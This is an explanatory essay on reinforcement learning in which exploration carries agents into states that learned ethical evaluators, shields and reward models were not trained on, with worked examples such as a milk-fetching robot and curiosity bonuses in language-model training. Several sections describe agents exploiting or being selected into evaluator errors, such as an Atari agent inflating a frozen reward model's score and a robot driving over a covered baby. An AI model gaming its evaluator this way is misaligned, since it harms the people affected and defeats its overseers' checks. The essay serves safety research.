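# How exploration takes AI agents into situations their ethical evaluators were not trained on

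## Exploring agents and the evaluators that judge them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. After each action it receives a number called the reward, and it gradually learns to choose actions that lead to more reward. A reward for finishing a task usually leaves out most of what people care about along the way, so some researchers add an ethical evaluator, a model trained on examples to score how ethically acceptable the agent's actions or states are. As the agent explores, it tends to reach situations that those examples did not cover, where the scores can be badly wrong even when the agent has done nothing to fool the evaluator.

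### A robot that fetches milk

Wu and Lin (2018) built a toy problem in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*. A robot starts in one corner of a room divided into a 10-by-10 grid, and there is milk in the opposite corner. Sixteen babies lie in between, five of them crying. The robot can move one square up, down, left or right. Moving onto a crying baby's square comforts the baby, and moving onto a quiet baby's square hurts it.

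The *state* is the information the agent has about its situation, here only the robot's coordinates. An *action* is one of the four moves. The *reward* is 20 for reaching the milk and −1 for any other step. An *episode* is one run from the starting corner to the milk. The *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state, and training changes this rule. In larger systems, the policy is usually a neural network.

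Each of the 48,620 shortest routes takes 18 steps, so it earns 20 − 17 = 3 points whether it crosses several quiet babies or none.

At the start the robot has no idea where the milk is. For every state s and action a it keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow, and it corrects the estimate after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, γ reduces the weight of later rewards, and α sets the size of the correction. The robot updates its estimate for a move only after making that move. If it always took the move that looked best so far, it could settle on a mediocre route and never find a better one, so Wu and Lin's robot sometimes moves at random. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) point out in *Trial without Error* that an agent that learns this way, without prior knowledge,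 will not avoid a catastrophic action until it has tried that action, or a similar one, and learned from the result.

Adding the missing penalties by hand requires a list of every morally concerning state and a penalty for each. Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *ME*, collect evidence that people are bad at this. Published reward functions for self-driving cars set the reward for a collision anywhere from −10 to −1000, and in one experiment experts needed four attempts on average to write a working reward function for a 4 by 4 grid. A learned evaluator is instead trained on judgements of a sample of cases and has to generalise to the rest.

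### Where the evaluator sits

The same evaluator can act as a filter, a penalty, the reward itself, or a critic of long-run consequences, depending on its place in the system.

A filter, or shield, stands between the agent and its environment. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) defines two designs. A pre-shield receives the history so far and the current observation, and returns the set of actions the agent may choose from. A post-shield also receives the agent's proposed action, and returns the action to be carried out. Saunders and colleagues built a post-shield for agents playing Atari games. A person watched each agent for about four and a half hours and vetoed actions classed as catastrophic, then a neural network trained to imitate the vetoes took over. In Pong and Space Invaders, the filter blocked all catastrophes. In Road Runner, where the catastrophes were more varied, deaths fell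 from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame but did not stop, because the agent found cases that the network failed to recognise.

A more basic limit of filters is that they can only take options away. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) describes a delivery robot that has to cross a narrow bridge. A shield can keep the robot from pushing people into the river, but rescuing someone already in the water is a separate task, which Dargasz leaves to a separately trained module.

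An evaluator that adjusts the reward receives the state and the action and outputs a penalty or bonus, which is added to the task reward. This changes what the agent learns but doesn't block any action. Saunders and colleagues also tested this version, with a large penalty and no blocking. Catastrophes became rare, but their rate never seemed to reach zero. In Pong, this was because the agent kept forgetting that the forbidden zone was bad and had to re-enter it from time to time to relearn this.

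Wu and Lin use the penalty position in a method they call ethics shaping, which compares the robot's policy with a record of human behaviour. If the robot favours an action more than people do, and people almost never take it, the robot receives a penalty. If people nearly always take an action and the robot favours it less, the robot receives a bonus. Both grow with the gap between the two policies, and in all other cases the reward is unchanged. The result is a proof of concept, because the "human" data was synthetic and consisted of random walks that followed two rules about babies 95% of the time. Still, the trained robot comforted more crying babies than the simulated humans had, because it learned to plan a whole route while they reacted only to babies next to them.

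An evaluator can also supply the reward itself. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes a general scheme in which people give feedback on an agent's behaviour, a reward model learns to predict that feedback from what the agent observed and did, and the agent trains to raise the model's score. People then don't have to judge every step of a very long training run, but the agent's whole objective depends on one learned model.

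Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025) come close to this arrangement in *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, with a language model as the evaluator. They first train a robot on a smaller version of the milk task. Then they fine-tune it with scores from GPT-4o-mini, prompted to rate each move from five ethical standpoints, such as duty-based ethics and the ethics of care. During fine-tuning, the combined moral score replaces the reward for reaching the milk, and a penalty for straying from the original policy keeps the robot heading there. GPT-4o-mini sometimes wrote that there was a sleeping baby to the right and that waking it went against its moral goals, then recommended going right anyway because the milk lay in that direction, even where going up would have brought the robot just as close. The larger GPT-4o did better with a similar prompt.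 Both models are old, so the example is a poor guide to how often a current model would make this mistake, but whenever any model does, the agent earns reward for the move that the evaluator wrongly favours.

The last position is the critic, a model that predicts the long-run consequences of an action. Given a state and an action, it forecasts a quantity such as the total harm to come or, for a safety critic, the probability of a later failure. Its output changes how training updates the policy, or which action the agent picks when it compares several. Critics are useful because some harms can no longer be prevented once they are visible. Saunders and colleagues limited their experiments to catastrophes that an overseer could avert just before they happened, and they note that a lost point in Pong often results from an error hundreds of frames earlier. The table of Q estimates in the milk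 room is a critic for the task reward. Each estimate is computed partly from the estimate for the next state, so one wrong score spreads backwards to the states that lead there.

Most of the work has gone into rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) reviewed papers published before January 2024 and sorted them by the component each modified to get ethical behaviour. Twenty-two changed the reward function, eight the policy and three the value function (the forecast of long-run reward). Many of those rewards were handwritten, but this focus on rewards means that a moral mistake would typically affect what the agent learns, with no step at which it could be vetoed.

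### Unfamiliar states and two sorts of uncertainty

An evaluator's *training distribution* is the range of cases it learned from and how often each kind appeared. An *unfamiliar* state, or out-of-distribution state, is one that is absent from that data or very rare in it. Even if the agent visits such a state often, the state remains unfamiliar until someone adds it to the evaluator's training set.

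Ethics shaping is an unusually clear example of what can happen there. If no person in the human record ever entered a particular square, Wu and Lin's formula assigns each of the four moves a probability of one quarter, which is too high to trigger the penalty and too low to trigger the bonus. The robot receives a zero, as it would for an innocuous step, so the score doesn't show whether people see no problem with the move or there is simply no data. The case of a neural network is less clear-cut, because it returns a score for any input, and that score may be right if the new case resembles the old ones in the ways that matter, but this isn't guaranteed. Leike and colleagues point out that machine-learning models typically give meaningful predictions only on inputs from the distribution they trained on, while a reward model has to be accurate on states the agent has never visited if it is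 to draw the agent towards good unexplored behaviour or steer it away from bad.

*Epistemic uncertainty* comes from a lack of data and can be reduced by collecting more. If a moral classifier (an evaluator trained on labelled descriptions of right and wrong conduct) has never met a case in which a robot finds an adult unconscious on the floor, a few hundred labelled cases of that kind would probably settle how people judge it. *Irreducible uncertainty* remains no matter how much data is collected. Suppose 60% of people think a robot should comfort a crying baby even if it wakes a sleeping one on the way, and 40% think it should not. More labels would measure that split more precisely but would not resolve the disagreement. A score near the middle of the scale could result from either kind of uncertainty, so the score alone does not show whether collecting more labels would help much.

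### Error, selection and exploitation

An agent can do something wrong with its evaluator's approval in three ways that look alike from the outside. Suppose the milk robot's evaluator is a moral classifier that judges camera images and was trained on pictures of babies lying in the open.

An error is undirected when the agent comes across it by chance. While looking for milk, the robot makes a random move and drives over a blanket with a baby under it. The classifier has no such case in its training data and scores the move as harmless. Errors of this sort can go in either direction, so the classifier might just as well penalise the robot for driving over a doll.

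The route over the blanket happens to save two steps. Training selects for higher-scoring behaviour, so after enough episodes the robot drives over the blanket every time. The policy keeps this wrongly approved route and drops the route over the doll, which was wrongly condemned. The agent can learn this with only a table of Q estimates and no representation of the classifier.

*Exploitation of the evaluator.* The agent has a model of the classifier, predicts that a covered baby will draw no penalty, and covers babies in order to drive over them. (Textbooks also use "exploitation" for an agent's use of what it has already learned, as opposed to exploration. That is a different and innocent thing.)

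Selection and exploitation are easy to confuse. Leike and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which researchers froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new Atari agent against it. The score from the reward model rose while the real game score collapsed. They say the agent learned to exploit the reward model, which is normal usage in the field, but selection explains the result without assuming that the agent modelled what was scoring it. An agent that does model its evaluator should change its behaviour when it learns that the evaluator has changed, while behaviour produced by selection should change only after further training.

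An agent that explores can, without trying to, find actions that the evaluator scores too highly, and training then reinforces those actions. This failure requires much less of the agent than deception does. It needs only an agent that tries new things, an evaluator that is sometimes too generous, and an update rule that favours higher scores.

### Why moral mistakes go uncorrected

An evaluator for physical safety can fail in the same way, but the consequences often reveal the mistake. If a robot drives off a staircase, its sensors register the impact and the episode ends. When Road Runner dies, the game deducts a life. Each event provides a counterexample with an undisputed label for a safety evaluator that missed the danger, though only after some harm has occurred.

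In the milk room, the agent receives a reward of −1 for hurting a baby, the same as for crossing an empty square. Dargasz describes a starker case, in which someone has fallen into a river and a delivery robot has not yet learned that a person in the water is a reason to act. The robot delivers its package, and the episode is a success by every measure the task provides. The correction has to come from outside, from what Dargasz calls a moral judge, such as a group of the system's stakeholders. If no judge reviews the episode, the training signal does not reflect the drowning.

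There is also no agreed standard for checking the evaluator. Dargasz notes that no ethical theory is widely accepted, and the disagreement shows up in experiments. Dubey and colleagues used a driving task in which elderly people were stranded in traffic. The agent trained on the consequentialist standpoint stayed in its lane more and rescued fewer of them than agents trained on the other standpoints. People would disagree about whether that is an evaluator's error or a defensible view. Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) argue in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* that combining the views into a single reward tends to hide the conflict.

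The contrast with physical safety is one of degree. Some physical damage, such as metal fatigue, gives no warning for years, and even a clear signal is not enough by itself, as the Pong agent's forgetting showed. People who suffer a moral wrong often protest, but protest comes late and only from those able to make it, and it has to reach the training process. In Wu and Lin's room, the crying is not even part of the robot's state. Leike and colleagues want agents to learn about unsafe states without visiting them, because a visit can do too much harm. If nobody reviews a moral wrong by Wu and Lin's robot, the harm still happens, and the robot learns only how many steps it took to reach the milk.

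## How exploration leads away from the evaluator's training data

A policy determines where an agent ends up as well as what it does there, so a change to the policy also changes the mix of states that the evaluator has to score. The *visitation distribution* describes that mix. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) defines it as

d^π(s) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s | π)

Here P(sₜ = s | π) is the probability that an agent following policy π is in state s at step t. The discount γ is the one from the Q update, and the factor 1 − γ makes the values add up to 1. The same paper proves a limit on how far the distribution can move when the policy changes from π to π′:

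Σₛ | d^π′(s) − d^π(s) | ≤ [2γ / (1 − γ)] × D

D, the average change in the policy, is half the sum of the absolute differences in action probabilities, averaged over the states that the old policy visits. The left-hand side is 0 if the two mixes of states are identical and 2 if they have no state in common. With γ = 0.99 the multiplier is 198, so the limit allows an almost complete replacement of the old mix when the average change is only about 1%. A robot could come close to this limit by turning left instead of right on its first step and otherwise keeping its old policy. The first step carries 1% of the weight, so D is only 0.01, but everything the robot sees afterwards may be new. Most changes of that size alter the mix of states much less.

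### Random actions and entropy bonuses

The simplest exploration rule, ε-greedy, makes the agent act at random with a small probability ε. With |A| available actions, the policy is

π(a | s) = 1 − ε + ε/|A| for the action with the highest estimate, and ε/|A| for each of the others

With ε = 0.1, the milk robot makes each of the three moves it doesn't favour 2.5% of the time. Over 18 steps, it has about a 75% chance of making at least one such move, but a particular sequence of five such moves occurs about once in 100 million attempts. The visitation distribution is therefore concentrated on the usual route, with a small share on nearby squares.

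This is a serious limitation when the reward is far away. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player must collect keys and avoid traps across 24 rooms. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) note in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* that an agent acting purely at random leaves the first room once every few million steps.

An entropy bonus also produces randomness, but through the training objective. Training adds a multiple of the policy's entropy to the reward:

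H(s) = − Σₐ π(a | s) log π(a | s)

Four equally likely moves have an entropy of 1.39 (using natural logarithms), while a policy that makes one move 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time has an entropy of 0.17. With an entropy bonus, the agent gives up a little reward to keep its actions varied, mostly in states where several actions look about equally good. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) point out in *CDE* that this bonus depends only on the probabilities, so it is the same whichever action the agent then samples. It makes the agent's actions more varied everywhere, including around states it has visited thousands of times, and does nothing to favour new states.

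### Bonuses for novelty

An exploration bonus is extra reward for reaching novel states. The agent trains on the sum of the task reward and the bonus, and the main methods differ in how they measure novelty.

The oldest approach is to count visits. If N(s, a) is the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s, the bonus is

β / √N(s, a)

where β sets its size. Suppose the milk robot values going up at 3.0 after 400 tries and going right at 2.8 after 4 tries. With β = 1, the bonuses are 0.05 and 0.5, so going right now looks better, at 3.3 against 3.05. If nothing good turns up there, the bonus shrinks and the robot goes back to its old move after about a dozen more tries. And because the bonus is part of the reward, the Q update carries it backwards to earlier states. The robot can learn to cross the whole room to reach a neglected corner, which random moves would almost never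 achieve.

Exact counts are useless when the state is a camera image, because hardly any image occurs twice. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced them with *pseudo-counts*. They train a model that assigns each image a probability ρ, show it the image once more, and record the new probability ρ′. The pseudo-count is

N̂ = ρ (1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

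If seeing a state once more raises the model's probability for it from 0.02 to 0.03, the pseudo-count is about 2. If the probability rises only to 0.0201, the pseudo-count is about 196, because one more example hardly changes a model that has already seen many like it. An agent trained with pseudo-counts learned to get through 15 of the 24 rooms in Montezuma's Revenge within 50 million frames, when most published agents scored close to zero.

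Prediction-error curiosity uses surprise in place of counts. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, train a model to predict what the agent will see after its action. The bonus is the squared error:

i = (η/2) ‖ φ̂(s′) − φ(s′) ‖²

φ(s′) is a numerical summary of the next state, φ̂(s′) is the prediction of that summary, and η sets the scale. They use a summary because an agent that had to predict raw pixels could spend forever watching leaves move in the wind. A second network learns to infer the agent's action from the summaries before and after it, so the summaries have no reason to include things that the agent can neither affect nor be affected by. With this bonus and no game reward at all, an agent crossed a significant part of the first level of Super Mario Bros.

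*Random network distillation*, the method Burda and colleagues introduced, has a stranger prediction problem. They create a neural network f with random weights and never train it. It turns each image x into a list of essentially arbitrary numbers. A second network, f̂, trains to reproduce those numbers on the images the agent has seen, and its error is the bonus:

i = ‖ f̂(x) − f(x) ‖²

The numbers are arbitrary, but the predictor's error is small on images like those the agent has already met and larger on others. To check this, Burda and colleagues trained the predictor on handwritten zeros mixed with varying numbers of images of another digit. Its error on new images of that digit was lower when it had trained on more examples of it. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, agents that received a bonus reward based on this error averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for the same training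 method without the bonus and 4,753 for an average human. The best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms.

The size of the bonus is hard to interpret. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) points out that the bonus is a distance between two lists of numbers, not a visit count, and that how fast it falls with repeated visits depends on how the predictor learns.

Burda and colleagues also observed that once an agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it would often keep jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. They suggest that such states are hard to reach and so remain rare in the agent's experience. Records of ordinary human conduct probably contain few near misses too, so an evaluator trained on such records might have little basis for judging the situations this agent keeps returning to.

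### How quickly 100 steps add up

In a hypothetical example, an agent starts each episode among states that the evaluator's training data covers, and at each step has a fixed probability p of leaving them for the rest of the episode. The chance that it is still in a covered state after 100 steps is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰.

| Chance of leaving at each step | Episodes that stay on familiar ground throughout | Average steps on familiar ground, out of 100 |
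|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 90% | 95 |
| 5% | about 0.6% | 19 |

If researchers test the evaluator only on familiar states, their accuracy figure covers 95% of what the first agent does and 19% of what the second does. It covers less in longer episodes. Over 1,000 steps, even the agent with the 0.1% chance leaves the familiar states in about 63% of episodes.

Real agents often return to familiar states, which would lower these numbers. The chance of leaving, p, also varies from state to state and changes during training. An agent with a novelty bonus can learn routes out of familiar states, so its p may rise as it improves.

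### Two measures of novelty

A novelty bonus rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar situations, so the agent seeks them out. Random actions also lead to unfamiliar situations, but only by chance, and the agent gets no reward for their novelty.

The novelty bonus compares a state with the agent's own history, while the evaluator's reliability depends on its training set. The same states are new to both if the evaluator was trained on the agent's history. Saunders and colleagues' catastrophe filter comes close, since it was trained on a few hours of play by the agent it later supervised. When the human labeller stops, the agent and the filter have seen mostly the same states, so a state that earns a large novelty bonus is likely to be new to the filter too. As the agent keeps playing, its history grows but the filter's training set doesn't, so states that are no longer new to the agent may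 still be new to the filter.

The mismatch is mostly harmless at the start of training. Everything is new to the milk robot, including squares with thousands of entries in the human record, so the bonus sends it to places the evaluator can judge well.

The problem is more worrying late in training. A robot that has driven over the blanket 10,000 times earns a bonus of only β/100 for doing it again, but the classifier still has not been trained on any examples of a covered baby. The bonus may have led the robot to this route and then faded, leaving the robot with a routine that the evaluator has no basis for judging. So a low novelty score for the agent is no evidence that the situation resembles the evaluator's training data.

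A better bonus of the same kind wouldn't close this gap. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) prove in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that bonuses for information gain, the reduction in an agent's uncertainty about how its environment works, shrink to zero once the agent is certain enough about what its actions do and what reward they bring. A robot can be certain that driving over a blanket moves it one square forward. If the evaluator supplies the reward, the robot can also be certain what score it will get, even if that score is wrong.

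Designers can measure novelty in other ways. One of the bonuses tested in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) resets every episode, so a state the agent has visited in a thousand earlier episodes counts as novel again in the next. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) measures a language model's novelty against a frozen earlier version of the model, so repetition doesn't reduce the bonus in the same way. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) trains a predictor once on a fixed set of familiar data and uses its error as a penalty. None of these methods measures novelty relative to the evaluator's training data unless someone designs it to.

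### Curiosity bonuses in language-model training

When a language model trains by reinforcement learning, each word or word fragment it writes (a token) is an action, and the text so far is the state. Much recent work uses mathematics problems because a program can check the final answer. Models trained this way tend to settle early on a few ways of solving problems. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists attempted fixes, including entropy bonuses, count-style bonuses and random network distillation.

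Counting has not carried over well. Dai and colleagues tried sorting whole responses into cells by their numerical summaries and counting visits to each cell, but most responses landed in the same or neighbouring cells. They turned to the model's surprise at its own response o to a question q:

B = − (1/T) Σₜ log π(oₜ | o₍<t₎, q)

T is the number of tokens, so B is high when the model wrote something it considered unlikely. They add it to the reward r with a cap:

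r̃ = r + ω min( |r|/κ, αB )

The weight ω falls during training, α sets the scale, and κ sets the cap. With ω = 1 and κ = 4, for example, the reward for a correct answer can rise from 1 to at most 1.25, and the reward for a wrong answer from −1 to at most −0.75. Dai and colleagues include the cap because without it the model could be rewarded for surprising but poor text, or could keep exploring and never settle on good answers. Their method raised scores on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, by about 3 points.

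Other researchers give the bonus only for correct answers. Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, found that training became unstable when every response could earn a random-network bonus, because the model could raise its reward by writing "novel garbage". *ExTra* (2026) rewards novelty relative to a memory of earlier responses, but only when the answer is correct. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* also requires a correct answer, and it caps the bonus at 20% of the maximum base reward. But *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes i-MENTOR, a method that applies its bonus to incorrect attempts.

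Even with the correctness condition, Punjwani and Goldblum found that adding the bonus directly to the reward made the model worse on tests of general knowledge. They attribute this to the mathematics reward, which covers a tiny part of what the model knows and does not measure damage to the rest. They now train an "explorer" model with the bonus, keep a selection of its correct solutions, and train a separate "student" on those. The student, which never receives the bonus, did better at mathematics than a model trained the standard way with the same amount of computation.

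These safeguards depend on an answer checker that is as reliable on strange solutions as on ordinary ones, which an ethical evaluator is not. If "correct" meant "approved by the moral classifier", the requirement that an answer be correct would rely on the classifier where it has the least training data. Dai and colleagues cap the bonus at a fraction of the reward, so an evaluator that overrated a response would also raise the limit on its bonus.

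Some training already adds a curiosity bonus to a reward that no program can check. In domains without checkable answers, *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) adds a standardised novelty bonus, weighted at 0.1, to a reward based on comparing responses in pairs. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sun, Chai and colleagues, 2025) adds a prediction-error bonus to the score of a reward model trained on human preferences. A token earns no bonus if it was the model's most likely choice, and the bonus fades as the predictor improves. Summaries written by the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model were on average 17% more diverse across several measures than with standard training, and the reward model's score rose from 0.90 to 0.95.

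The summaries became more varied with no measured loss of quality, but the same reward model measured quality and supplied the training reward. If it overrated unusual summaries, the quality scores would have gone up too. The human raters did not check for this, since they compared only diversity. The trained models also did better than the standard ones on a separate benchmark judged by GPT-4, which is some reassurance.

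### A novelty reward for robots

Robots present a harder version of the problem, because a bonus conditional on success is worthless on a task the robot has never completed. Yardımcı (2026), in *Venture*, therefore pays for novelty before any success. The policy is a large pretrained model that turns camera images and an instruction into arm movements, and its training reward is

r′ = r + β max(z, 0)

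where z is the random-network error, standardised against its recent average. A state earns a bonus only while it is more novel than what the robot has met lately.

Yardımcı set β so that the novelty reward from an average episode equals one tenth of the reward for one success. If the novelty reward were larger than the task reward, the robot might drop an object or leave its workspace just because that was new. Replaying 900 stored episodes, Yardımcı found that the novelty reward stayed close to one tenth when the running averages started from real data, but was 2.3 to 2.9 times the reward for a success when they started from default values.

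In the first pair of training runs, the bonus didn't help the robot learn new tasks, which was its main purpose. On 65 simulated tasks that the robot could not do at the start, it succeeded in 3 of 1,156 attempts with the bonus and 5 of 1,106 without. This is weak evidence either way, because there was only one run with the bonus and one without. However, after training the predictor on tasks the robot could already do, Yardımcı found that the novelty signal scored an episode of an unsolved task as more novel than an episode of a solved one 82% to 84% of the time, where chance would be 50%.

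The one-tenth rule protects the task reward by comparing the novelty bonus with the reward for success, but it doesn't address how the bonus compares with an ethical penalty. If the evaluator's penalty for a minor wrong were smaller than the novelty bonus the robot could earn in the process, committing the wrong would increase the robot's total reward.

### Bonuses that reward noise

Novelty bonuses don't always take an agent somewhere new. An agent that earns reward for prediction errors can get stuck in front of a source of randomness, such as a television showing static, because its predictions never improve. Burda and colleagues saw this in Montezuma's Revenge when they tried a bonus for errors in predicting the next image. The game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, so an agent near a doorway could not predict which room it would be in next, and it ended up going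 back and forth between two rooms. Random network distillation avoids this trap because it rewards errors in predicting a fixed function of the current image.

Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, show that the problem goes beyond prediction errors. They describe a machine with an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice. It can inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but switches off a display. Or it can keep playing with the display, which shows random digits and colours according to a rule the agent already knows. The agent can hear the alarm either way, so only inspecting teaches it anything extra.

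A count-based bonus provably favours the display whenever the agent plans over 64 steps or more, because the display keeps producing varied observations. Rewards for surprising observations and for *empowerment*, the agent's influence over what it will observe, also favour the display. Rewards for information gain favour inspection as long as later rewards count for less than earlier ones. The proofs concern policies that maximise each bonus exactly in a tiny artificial world, so they don't show what a trained agent would do.

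A novelty bonus is therefore an unreliable guide to where new judgements would most help the evaluator. An agent might produce endless variations on one meaningless scene and never reach the situation where the evaluator is badly wrong.

### New states without a bonus

An agent can still reach unfamiliar states with the bonus switched off, because getting better at a task opens up states that a beginner can't reach. In Montezuma's Revenge, a key earns points and opens a door to another room, so an agent that learns to collect keys for the points will see new rooms with or without the bonus. The bound at the start of this section applies to any change of policy, whatever the reason.

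*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) compares two language models that search for documents to answer questions. One earned reward only for correct answers, and the other also earned a small bonus for retrieving a set of documents that no other attempt in the same batch had retrieved. The model without the bonus expanded its range of solvable problems more. A technical fault stopped the other model's training after 700 of 1,000 steps, so the comparison isn't quite fair, but the range clearly can grow without a bonus.

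Malegaonkar and colleagues found something similar in a game where the agent has to discover an invisible path and returns to the start whenever it steps off. With a reward only for finishing, the two strongest designs succeeded 16% and 17% of the time. Adding a small reward for each step of progress raised this to 75% and 67%, with no novelty bonus. In another experiment, they added a small penalty for each step off the path. The penalty didn't change the best possible policy, but every agent stopped exploring and its success rate fell to zero. When they added a novelty bonus as well, the two strongest designs succeeded 55% to 59% of the time, about as often as with the bonus and no penalty.

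An evaluator that mildly penalises unfamiliar actions would enter the reward in the same way as the penalty in that game, though the game's penalty had no moral meaning. It could stop an agent from learning its task, and a bonus that got the agent exploring again might also cancel out the evaluator's penalties.

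## How errors on unfamiliar states become learned behaviour

An evaluator scores every state it receives, and training uses each score in the same way whether the evaluator was trained on thousands of similar examples or none. When there were none, what the agent learns depends on whether the score is too high or too low, and on whether the error leads the agent back to the same state.

### What a network returns far from its data

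Many neural networks consist of ReLU units, which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions and computes a simple linear formula in each. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) worked out the consequence in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. Take an input x and multiply it by a larger and larger number α. Eventually the input stays inside one outermost region, where the score for each class k is

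fₖ(αx) = α (vₖ · x) + aₖ

with vₖ and aₖ fixed. The gap between the top two scores grows in proportion to α. Because the classifier exponentiates the scores to get probabilities, its confidence in the leading class tends to 100%. With two classes, a gap of 2 means 88% confidence and a gap of 20 means more than 99.9999%. The proof works for almost every direction x and needs only that no two classes share the same vₖ in that region. Telling the classifier to abstain when its confidence is low doesn't help, since its confidence is high.

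In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found nearly the opposite on more realistic inputs. They trained image and text models on eight datasets and tested them on shifted data, such as noisy photographs and sketches of familiar objects. The further the inputs were from the training data, the closer the predictions came to a constant, which was roughly the best answer a model could give without looking at the input. For an ordinary classifier, that answer is the proportion of each label in the training set.

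Kang and colleagues' explanation is that trained layers respond strongly to patterns common in the training data and weakly to others. The signal from an unfamiliar input shrinks from layer to layer, until the output depends mostly on the network's biases, the fixed numbers that each layer adds regardless of the input. This tendency had exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to mislead the model. The researchers say they cannot yet tell exactly when to rely on it.

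Both results can be true because they concern different kinds of distance. Hein and colleagues consider inputs that grow without limit, but a pixel has a maximum brightness, so, as they point out, their theorem doesn't directly apply to images. A moral classifier that judges camera images therefore seems more likely to drift towards its average answer, while one that reads speeds, forces or numbers of people seems more at risk of becoming overconfident as those values grow.

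Other kinds of network show versions of each behaviour. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) caution in *Exactness at Inference* that results about ReLU don't automatically carry over to smoother units, but a network they measured that used GELU, one such unit, also diverged in both directions. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) proves, under an assumption about how the network's attention behaves on remote inputs, that certain models for tabular data make the same prediction for every far-off input, so they are no more accurate there than a constant answer would be.

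A critic outputs a quantity, such as expected harm, with no confidence score that could become too high on unfamiliar states. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) shows that simple ReLU networks trained by gradient descent become linear along any direction away from the origin. If a critic has learned from a slow robot that harm rises gradually with speed, it may predict the same gradual rise at speeds where a collision would kill someone.

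### When most of the examples were acceptable

Suppose annotators labelled 90% of a moral classifier's training examples acceptable. If its predictions drift towards the average label on unfamiliar scenes, it will give any sufficiently strange scene a score of about 0.9 and, with a cut-off of 0.5, approve it. The score reflects the mix of labels and contains almost no information about the scene. A classifier trained mostly on examples of misconduct would instead reject unfamiliar scenes. The people who assembled the data may never have considered that the mix would have this effect.

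Designers can choose this default. Kang and colleagues gave a model photographs from ten categories and scored it +1 for naming the right category, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. A model trained to predict these points learned that naming any given category scores −3.5 on average, so it abstained more often as the photographs became noisier. A standard classifier did about as well on familiar photographs but almost never abstained.

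An ethical evaluator could use the same method. For example, approving an acceptable act could score +1, approving a wrong one −20, and blocking any act 0. With the same mix of labels, 90% of them acceptable, approval scores 0.9 − 2.0 = −1.1 on average, so an evaluator that falls back on this average for unfamiliar acts will block them, including the harmless ones.

### A bound on the average error

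Write μ(s) for the share of state s in the evaluator's training distribution and e(s) for the size of its error there. The average error the agent meets depends on its visitation distribution d^π:

Σₛ d^π(s) e(s) = Σₛ μ(s) [ d^π(s) / μ(s) ] e(s) ≤ C × Σₛ μ(s) e(s)

C is the largest value of d^π(s)/μ(s). The sum on the far right is the average error on the training distribution, which designers can estimate with held-out examples. If no state is more than three times as common in the agent's experience as in the training data, an average error of 2% can become at most 6%.

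Theorists use the same kind of ratio to analyse reinforcement learning from stored data. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it a concentrability coefficient and distinguishes a version for a single policy from a much more demanding one that must hold for all policies. An exploring agent goes through many policies before its final one, so a good ratio for the final policy doesn't guarantee that the evaluator's training data covered the states it scored earlier.

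The ratio can also grow exponentially with the number of steps under some policies, as *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) points out. Suppose the people in the training record turned left or right at random at each of 20 junctions, and every sequence of turns leads to a different room. A robot that always turns left ends up in a room that about one in a million of those people reached, so the ratio for that room is about a million.

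If the agent reaches a state that is absent from the training distribution, μ(s) is zero and the ratio has no finite value. *Policy-Aware Model Learning for Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) sets the ratio to infinity in this case, so the bound no longer limits the error. One visit to a covered baby is enough to cause this.

Tang, Chen and He (2026) prove a related bound for reward models in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*. They replace the largest ratio with √(1 + χ²), where χ² measures the overall mismatch between the two distributions, and multiply it by the root-mean-square training error. This makes the bound less sensitive to a single over-visited state, but they must also assume that the agent only encounters cases that the training distribution can produce.

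An infinite bound doesn't mean that the average error is large. If the agent spends 0.1% of its time in unsupported states, mistakes there can add at most 0.1 percentage points to the share of states it misjudges. What matters for the average is how much time the agent spends in such places. In an illustrative case, an evaluator is wrong about 2% of familiar states and 30% of unfamiliar ones:

| Share of unfamiliar states | Calculation | Total error |
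|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 30% | 2.3% |
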